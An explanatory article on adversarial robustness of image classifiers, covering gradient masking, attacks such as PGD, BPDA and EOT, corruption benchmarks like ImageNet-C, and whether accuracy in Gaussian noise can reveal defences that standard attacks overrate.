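# Can corruption benchmarks detect gradient masking that adversarial attacks miss?

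## Gradient masking and the two ways of testing robustness

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. In a well-known case, adding a faint calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers have written hundreds of papers proposing defences, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

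Gradient masking is a common reason for the failures. Most attacks find adversarial examples by following the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. If a defence makes those gradients useless as a guide, the attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Ford and colleagues proposed a check that takes little compute: test whether the defended model also does better on images with random noise.

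### Threat models and robust accuracy

The threat model defines which changes an attacker may make, and therefore how small a "slight" change must be. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common rule for small images is an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. An ℓ2 bound limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and 0.5 is a usual limit. These rules permit quite different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. An ℓ2 bound of 0.5 forbids that, but it lets the attacker concentrate the whole permitted change in a handful of pixels. In the white-box setting, the attacker also knows the network's weights and the design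 of the defence.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a stated attack has altered them within a stated threat model. A better attack can lower it, so it is an upper limit on the true figure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that gets 87% of clean test images right and had a reported robust accuracy of 47% at 8/255. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the same network with a stronger set of attacks and got 44%. Most defences come with no proof of a lower limit, but occasionally one does. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein's attacks give 93.96% and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true figure is between the two.

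### How an attack searches

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label y, and tries to push it up. The gradient ∇L holds one number for each pixel value: the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. Starting from the original image, or from a random point near it, the version for ℓ∞ bounds repeats this step:

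x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and "sign" keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel value. If a value has moved further from the original than permitted, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step as large as the limit allows.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. In adversarial training, PGD keeps generating altered images, and the network learns to label them correctly. They gave a reason to trust PGD as a test, too. When they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That may well be right for the networks they examined, but it gives little assurance of robustness when the gradients don't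 help an attack find adversarial images.

### Why a failed attack has two readings

When PGD finds no adversarial examples against a new defence, there may be none within the bound, or there may be many that PGD failed to find. Robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an attack gives an upper bound on the size of change needed to fool a model, whereas a security guarantee requires a lower bound.

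Goodfellow also offers an example small enough to work through by hand. Take the staircase function

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

where "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number. On an ordinary graph it looks like a straight line, and putting it in front of a network does nothing beyond rounding the input to 8 bits. But between its jumps it is flat, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Now imagine a classifier with a single input, brightness, whose score rises smoothly and which answers "light" above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The input is 0.51, "light" is correct, and the attacker may move it by up to 8/255. Without the staircase the nearest error is 0.01 away, and PGD walks straight to it. With the staircase in front, the boundary shifts from 0.5 to about 0.498, which is next to nothing, but the slope at 0.51 is now exactly zero. Started from the original input, PGD computes a step of zero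 and stays put for as many iterations as anyone cares to run, so the evaluation records a robust classifier. Meanwhile errors fill about 31% of the interval the attacker may use, down from 34% before the "defence". Someone picking points at random would hit one within a few tries. (With thousands of pixels and so small a bound, random picking rarely works, which is why attackers want gradients in the first place.)

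Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, make the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose a network outputs only its most likely class instead of probabilities. Tiny changes to the input then no longer change the output, but the network still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker has "fewer clues" but can train a smooth substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original network, where they very often work too.

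Masking can also arise from plain arithmetic. A network produces raw scores, called logits, and turns them into probabilities. Writing z(i) for the logit of class i and p(i) for its probability, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇z(i), summed over the classes i other than y

If the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient here is close to 0, and a computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any decision. Croce and Hein found the effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81% clean accuracy. Their refined PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, reduced accuracy only to 80%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40%. The defence's original paper reported 43%, so its evaluation had avoided this error. Dividing the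 logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

Gradient masking can also occur in networks that were not designed to resist attacks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on all three convolutional models, which kept some accuracy even when the attack could change the image without limit. The cause was again numerical, because the gradients came out as zero. As far as Mahmood and colleagues knew, every earlier case of masking had come from an attempt at defence. Networks that round their internal numbers heavily to save memory have a similar problem, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out, because rounding is a step function and its gradient is zero between steps.

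*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. The figures above fit that view, since a weak attack may overstate robustness by three points or by forty.

### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. It describes three forms and a way to get around each.

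Shattered gradients occur when a defence contains a step with no derivative, or with a wrong one. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value such as 0.66 with the string 1111110000, one digit for each of ten thresholds, which cannot change smoothly. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defended network forwards unchanged but replaces the step with a similar smooth function when computing gradients. If the step returns roughly what it receives, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, thermometer encoding on its own kept 50% accuracy against an attack devised by its inventors, but 0% against BPDA.

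Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If the defence resizes the image at random or switches off random neurons, a gradient computed for one draw is a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages over many draws t:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the attacker follows the mean of the sampled gradients. For stochastic activation pruning, the defence that switches off neurons, ten draws per step were enough to provide useful gradients, and accuracy fell to 0% at 0.031.

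Vanishing and exploding gradients usually appear when a defence runs a long loop before classifying, for instance one that repeatedly adjusts the image to make it look more natural. The unrolled loop is effectively an extremely deep network, and gradients passing back through it become vanishingly small or extremely large. The remedy is reparameterisation. If the loop is g, the attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z, bypassing the loop. These pairings of problem and remedy are rules of thumb, and Athalye and colleagues themselves used BPDA against one defence that runs such a loop.

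Athalye and colleagues tried their new attacks on the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy, and one partly, leaving 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their robustness claims. Nine papers from one conference is a small sample, but all had passed peer review, and most included attempts to attack their own defences. Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking, and new defence papers such as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still use their guidelines.

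An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, with full knowledge of how it works. Designing one takes skill and time, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 published models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 on RobustBench,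 a public leaderboard that uses it. But AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so a defence can defeat it without being robust. A defence can be called genuine if its robust accuracy holds up against strong adaptive attacks or has been proved.

### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark has no attacker in it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and altered them in 15 ways:

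- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C consists of 75 altered versions of the ImageNet test set, made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. The alterations do not depend on the model under test, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them.

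Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would give the hard ones more weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network. If E(c,s) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c,s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, has a corruption error of 80 in Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness. AlexNet's own average errors on those corruptions are 88.6% and 56.5%, according to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), so ResNet-50 gets roughly 71% of the noisy images wrong and 32% of the brightened ones. Its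 mCE is 76.7.

A low mCE may reflect little more than good accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error from its corruption error, they found negligible change between AlexNet and ResNet. A test of a defence therefore needs to compare the defended model with an undefended one of similar design, and to take into account the clean accuracy of both. The simplest such comparison is the noise test that Ford and colleagues proposed, which measures accuracy in Gaussian noise with and without the defence.

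### Nearness and volume

Ford and colleagues express both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set E, meaning all the inputs a classifier gets wrong. Let d(x, E) be the distance from an image x to the nearest member of E, and ε the attacker's limit. Then

adversarial robustness = P[ d(x, E) > ε ], for a clean image x drawn at random

corruption robustness = P[ x′ is not in E ], for a corrupted image x′ drawn at random

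An adversarial evaluation measures how close the nearest error is to an input, while a corruption benchmark measures what share of a noise, fog or blur distribution consists of errors. Neither quantity is defined using gradients, but finding the nearest error requires a search, and practical searches mostly use gradients. Estimating the share of errors requires only running the classifier on corrupted images and counting mistakes, which makes corruption benchmarks an appealing way to detect gradient masking. The staircase stopped PGD completely but barely changed the share of errors in the interval.

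Neither quantity determines the other for an error set of arbitrary shape. A thin region of errors can lie very close to an image yet fill almost none of the noise around it, and a large region of errors can lie well outside the attacker's reach. Corruption tests can therefore be wrong in either direction. A false alarm is a genuine defence that shows no gain, or a loss, on the corruption test. A false pass is a model that gains on the corruption test although its claimed or supposed adversarial robustness is absent or much overstated. The false pass is more dangerous for anyone relying on the defence, because it seems to confirm a robustness figure that was already wrong.

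Whether corruption benchmarks catch masking that adversarial attacks miss also depends on which attacks are meant. They may be weak or standard ones, such as a few steps of PGD or off-the-shelf AutoAttack. This claim can be checked in hindsight, once an adaptive attack has broken the defence, by seeing whether the defence's accuracy on noisy inputs would have revealed the masking. Or the claim may be that corruption tests also catch masking that adaptive attacks miss. That would be far more valuable but is much harder to establish, because nobody can tell a true detection from a false alarm until a still better attack or a proof arrives.

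## Why errors in random noise should predict nearby adversarial examples

The noise test relies on the error sets of real classifiers being fairly regular. If error sets could have any shape, we could not use accuracy in noise to infer anything about the nearest error. The simplest regular shape is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a half-space, the error rate in Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error.

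### The half-space formula

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Suppose it correctly classifies a clean image x₀ at ℓ2 distance d from the decision boundary. We add Gaussian noise z, an independent random number for each pixel value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and assume the noise doesn't change the correct label.

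Movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. If u is the vector of length 1 in that direction, this part is u·z. It is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is Gaussian too, with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes an error when u·z exceeds d. Its error rate in noise, μ, is therefore

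μ = P[ u·z > d ] = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for error rates below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through the case of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions n, but the length of a typical noise vector does, because it is σ√n. That length is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, where it is more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. The noisy images lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius 5.54 centred on the original image, and the boundary cuts off a cap with 1% of that surface. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to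 its equator, so even a boundary that cuts off such a small cap passes close to the centre.

The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.13 away when the error rate is 10%, 0.31 away when it is 0.1%, and 0.48 away when it is one in a million. To withstand an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, a linear classifier could misclassify only about three in ten million noisy images.

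With more than two classes there are several boundaries, so one half-space no longer describes the error set. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) derives the exact error rate for a linear model in this case using a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The extra boundaries change the distance to the nearest error only modestly. With ten classes, that distance would be at most 0.31 instead of 0.23, and only if the 1% were split evenly among nine half-spaces that don't overlap.

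### Curved boundaries

The formula only approximates the behavior of neural networks because their boundaries are not flat. Theorists had studied the linear case and its extensions before 2019. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the random noise a linear classifier can tolerate is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √n.

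Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to curved boundaries. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, with a smaller ball meaning a sharper bend. The √n relation still holds if the curvature is below a certain limit, but for purely random noise that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a demanding condition for images. In their main experiment, they picked a random subspace of m dimensions, searched it for the smallest change that altered the network's answer, and compared the size of that change with the prediction, √(n/m) times the unrestricted distance. For four networks, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average ratio of measured to predicted size stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. This agreement is impressive,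 but the experiment did not test single random directions, where their theoretical bounds are also loosest.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested random noise itself. Their analysis assumed only that the decision boundary near an image fits between two parallel planes. On 200 ImageNet images, they measured the noise size at which VGG-19, a standard network, changed its answer for 1.5% of random perturbations. An estimate based on the adversarial distance predicted this size accurately, even though they had fitted its only free constant to a linear classifier of digits.

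### How closely networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples are closer than the error rate in noise would suggest. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error, which the half-space formula predicts is 2.33σ away. They tested networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on noisy images, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

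Most of the points in Ford and colleagues' plots lie close to the predicted line. But each point is a median over 50 images, which hides much of the variation, and the paper doesn't report a single measure of fit. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, and its nearest known errors were further away than its errors in noise implied. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerable σ and the distance to the nearest known error on average, but training on noise increased σ more and adversarial training increased the distance more. This suggests that the noise test will understate the benefit of adversarial training.

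For individual images, the distance the formula predicts can differ from the distance an attack finds. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted that the nearest error would be 0.081 away, and PGD found one at 0.159. (The error rate printed with that example, 0.21%, would give a distance of 0.115, so it is probably a misprint for 2.1%.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which predicts a poodle error at about 0.25. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any class found an error 0.024 away, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error.

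Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. In the slices for these two images, the error found with noise and the error found with PGD lie in the same connected region, which has a nearly straight edge. Other slices are less regular, and in one the two errors belong to different classes.

### A bound that holds for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not require the boundary to be flat, though its conclusion is weaker. It is related to the old result that, of all regions in the plane with a given area, the disc has the shortest perimeter. The inequality replaces area with probability under Gaussian noise, and the disc with a half-space. It states that, of all sets that the noise hits with a given probability, a half-space grows the least when one adds every point within a distance r of it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018)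 credits the first proof to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974.

Let x′ be a noisy copy of an image, E the error set and μ the probability that x′ falls in E. Then for every distance r,

P[ d(x′, E) ≤ r ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

with equality when E is a half-space. Now choose r to be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error, so that the left side is one half. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives 0 ≥ Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ, or

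median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

for any μ below one half. (Above that, most noisy copies are errors already and the median distance is zero.) The right side is the half-space formula again, now as an upper limit for every classifier. If a network gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. Architecture, training and gradients make no difference.

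The bound can also show that an attack has missed nearby errors. If PGD run from the noisy copies in this example gives a median distance of 0.6, the bound proves that PGD missed closer errors, even if no better attack has found them. This proof of masking works only for ℓ2 distances from noisy images and only for deterministic classifiers, whose error set is fixed.

Ford and colleagues made this comparison for five models, though not to look for masking. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and compared the median distance to an error with the bound. For all five models, the distance was close to the bound, so these networks could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had improved robustness around noisy images mostly by reducing those errors.

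Similar theorems exist for other settings. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) links test error to the average distance to the nearest error for data on a high-dimensional sphere, where the best error set is a cap. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) relies mainly on the Gaussian inequality. But test error isn't the only source of adversarial examples, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites results in which they exist even for classifiers that make no errors on ordinary data.

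### From noisy images back to the clean one

Robustness claims for defences concern clean images, which the theorem does not cover. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, nearly all noise vectors have lengths between 5.3 and 5.8. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a classifier is wrong about every point more than 5.71 from the clean image x₀ and right about every nearer point. It gets about 1% of noisy copies wrong, and a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error, about 25 times the distance the half-space formula predicts.

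No real classifier looks like that, but the example shows that for clean images, the link between noise errors and nearby errors rests on observation rather than proof. The link depends on boundaries being roughly flat, which the experiments above support for the networks they covered. A genuine defence can still break the pattern, as an adversarially trained digit classifier does.

### Why low noise error proves nothing

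The inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, but no lower bound. For example, suppose the errors form a small ball of radius 0.05 centred 0.1 away from the clean image x₀. An attacker needs to move the image by only 0.05 to reach an error, but the noise vectors are around 5.54 long, so no feasible number of random samples would land in the ball, and the measured error rate would be zero.

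Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had already noted in 2015 that robustness to random noise gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance. Training can exploit the gap: *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding random perturbations during training improved robustness to such perturbations but left worst-case robustness near zero. (A classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of its input is a different matter, because its accuracy in noise can yield a proven radius.)

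The noise test can therefore cast doubt on a defence but can't confirm that it works. If a defence is reported to greatly improve ℓ2 robustness but makes as many errors in noise as the undefended model, the upper limit on the distance from noisy images to the nearest error has not changed. The reported gain on clean images would then require the decision boundary to have changed shape in an unusual way, which is good reason to be suspicious. If the defence makes fewer errors in noise, the upper limit has risen, but the nearest error may be as close as before.

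Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, go further and argue that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial weakness at all. For a flat boundary at distance d, they prove that a random point from a ball of radius L around the image is an error with probability at most

½ (1 − d²/L²)^(n/2)

which shrinks exponentially as the dimension n grows. They also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. Perturbations five times as long as the successful attack caused an error on only 2.6% of these images, and perturbations ten times as long did so on 41%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, perturbations ten times as long worked on 2.5%.

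This result is compatible with the noise test because the two papers use noise of very different lengths. Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise fixed as the dimension n grows, while Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel value, so its total length grows with √n. In Ford and colleagues' example, the noise is 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. At that length, the bound of Sutton and colleagues is about 3%, which is consistent with the true error rate of 1%. At five times the distance, the bound is about 3 in 10²⁸. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to produce errors that one can count, because a test on which both models score almost perfectly cannot distinguish them.

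The CIFAR-10 results of Sutton and colleagues support the noise test more strongly than their theorem does. If the boundaries were flat and lay at the distances their attack found, 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long should have found errors for at most about 2 images in 10,000, but they found errors for 41%. The attack may have overestimated the distances, since it looked for the nearest error along only one direction per image, or the boundaries may bend towards the image.

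### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distances

Everything so far concerns ℓ2 distance, whereas many defences claim robustness within an ℓ∞ bound such as 8/255. For a linear classifier the conversion is simple. Franceschi and colleagues give the distances from x₀ to the boundary as

ℓ2 distance = |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₂

ℓ∞ distance = |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The second formula holds because an attacker who may move every pixel value by ε does best to move each one in the direction that its weight favours, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁.

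So the ℓ∞ distance is the ℓ2 distance multiplied by ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, and that ratio depends on how evenly the weights are spread. In the running example, with a 1% error rate, σ = 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.23, the possibilities are:

| Weights of the linear model | ℓ∞ distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| All 3,072 the same size | 0.0042, or 1.07/255 |
| A random direction | 0.0053, or about 1.34/255 |
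| Equal on 54 pixel values, zero elsewhere | 0.032, or just over 8/255 |
| All on one pixel value | 0.23, or about 59/255 |

All four models make the same number of errors in Gaussian noise, but the first two fail badly against an attacker with a budget of 8/255, and the other two withstand it. A defence could therefore gain real ℓ∞ robustness by making a network rely on fewer pixels, without reducing its errors in noise, and the noise test would wrongly flag it. Conversely, if a network makes fewer errors in noise but spreads its weights more evenly, its ℓ∞ distance may not grow. The noise test is more reliable for ℓ2 claims than for the ℓ∞ claims that dominate the leaderboards.

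### Why the test needs no gradients

Two models with the same error set have the same expected score in noise, even if one has smooth gradients and the other has none. Spoiling a model's gradients without changing its error set can therefore make PGD miss adversarial examples, but it cannot improve the score. The score also takes little compute to estimate, since 10,000 noisy images give a sampling error of about a tenth of a percentage point when the error rate is near 1%. Ford and colleagues call error in noise a "computationally tractable evaluation metric", in contrast to exact adversarial robustness, which requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test image.

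The evidence linking the volume of errors to their distance depends more on gradients than the test itself does. Ford and colleagues could not compute the true distance to the nearest error, so in both comparisons they used the nearest error that PGD found. On a masked model, PGD would overestimate this distance. They also limited the search around clean images to a distance of 1, which cuts off any larger value. The models they compared were not known for masking, and Croce and Hein's stronger attacks later lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 8/255 by only three points. Still, errors that PGD missed could explain some of that network's departure from the line.

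One small experiment in the paper's appendix avoids the problem. For a single CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 0.05 and an error rate of about 1.7%, the half-space formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many errors that they had found by random sampling alone. Each was about 2.8 away from the clean image, but averaging cancels most of the noise parallel to the boundary. The averaged image was itself an error and was only 0.33 away, so they had found a nearby error without using gradients.

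## Six image-preprocessing defences tested in Gaussian noise

The claim that failed defences do not improve accuracy in noise comes from one experiment on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy of six published defences that other researchers had already broken, using images with Gaussian noise. All six defences alter the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

### How the six defences work

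*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested three of the six defences. One of them, bit-depth reduction, rounds each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels about 36/255 apart. It is a much coarser version of Goodfellow's staircase. Rounding removes most small changes, but a small change to a value near a threshold can move it a whole level. If the pixel values in an image are evenly spread, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can push about 44% of them over a threshold, and each of those moves by more than four times that limit.

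JPEG compression converts blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients and rounds them. The rounding discards faint detail, including part of an adversarial change. Like the previous defence, JPEG compression has shattered gradients because it rounds. Guo and colleagues ran JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100.

Total variance minimisation discards a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the image from the rest. If M is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, it looks for the image z that minimises

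‖M · (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The first term keeps z close to x at the retained pixels. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth images, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The gradients are shattered because this optimisation is hard to differentiate through, and stochastic because the choice of pixels changes on every run.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that classifiers tolerate a little natural noise. The defence replaces 100 pixels, about one in a thousand, with randomly chosen neighbours. It picks mostly background pixels, because attacks tend to alter the whole image while classifiers rely mainly on the object. A wavelet filter, a standard tool for removing noise from photographs, then smooths the result. Pixel deflection also has shattered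 and stochastic gradients.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes random resizing and padding. The defence resizes a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random width between 299 and 330, then pads it with zeros to 331 × 331. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. An attacker can differentiate through any one of them, so the gradients are stochastic but not shattered.

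The sixth defence is a neural network that cleans the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser to reproduce the clean pixels. It removed much of the adversarial change, but the classifier amplified the remainder layer by layer, and accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. They then trained the denoiser to reproduce the classifier's response instead, by minimising

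‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised adversarial image, and f gives the classifier's logits. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to 75.2%, although the denoised images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images had been. This denoiser involves no randomness and has a usable derivative throughout. It has no obfuscated gradients at all.

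Ford and colleagues say that all six defences cause "vanishing gradients", but they use the term loosely. Under the stricter classification of Athalye and colleagues, none of the six belongs in the category of vanishing and exploding gradients.

### Reported robustness and adaptive attacks

Most of the reported figures are for attackers who did not know about the defence. Guo and colleagues used a "gray-box" setting, in which the attacker has the network's weights but is unaware of the preprocessing. Prakash and colleagues likewise attacked the classifier without the defence in front of it. Liao and colleagues called their attacks white-box but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the usual word.

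In a 2017 competition with 107 defence teams, a version of the guided denoiser came first, and random resizing and padding, combined with a form of adversarial training, came second. The competing attackers did not know which defence they would face.

Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about the randomisation. The strongest attacks were designed to find one change that would fool the network under 21 chosen patterns at once, and one of these attacks reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The team considered attacking all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible".

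| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Reported accuracy under attack | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Shattered | Weak, by its testers' own account | Bypassed |
| JPEG compression | Shattered | Weak, by its testers' own account | Bypassed |
| Total variance minimisation | Shattered and stochastic | 31–48% | Bypassed |
| Pixel deflection | Shattered and stochastic | 82–98% | 0% at 4/255 |
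| Guided denoiser | None | 75% at 4/255, 69% at 16/255 | 0% at 4/255 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 33% under the strongest attack tried | 0% at 0.031 |

The reported figures are not comparable, because the attacks differ and so do the images included. The figures for pixel deflection and random resizing are based only on images that the classifier got right before the attack, while the others are based on all images.

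Athalye and colleagues broke the first three defences and random resizing. They used BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and BPDA combined with EOT against total variance minimisation. They bypassed each of Guo and colleagues' transformations separately but reported accuracy only for the strongest, where it fell from over 60% to 0%. Their changes to the images were a sixth as large, relative to the image, as those behind the 31–48% in the table. They needed only EOT against random resizing. The attack draws a fresh sample of resizing patterns at every step, so it doesn't have to cover all 12,528 patterns. It reduced accuracy to 0% even when an image had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten.

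Ford and colleagues cite that paper for the failure of all six defences, but it does not test pixel deflection or the guided denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018) broke those two in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Breaking pixel deflection required BPDA. For the denoiser, they ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

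*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) confirmed several of these failures with a set of attacks, including one that needs no gradients. That attack estimates the slope by comparing the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points. With perturbations of only 2/255, accuracy fell from 75% to 0% for the guided denoiser and from 36% to below 1% for random resizing.

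### The noise experiment

Ford and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each defence in Gaussian noise. None of the six improved it. They ran ten trials for every point and drew error bars of one standard deviation. For comparison, they included an ImageNet network trained on images with noise of up to σ = 0.4. The paper doesn't include a table of the plotted values.

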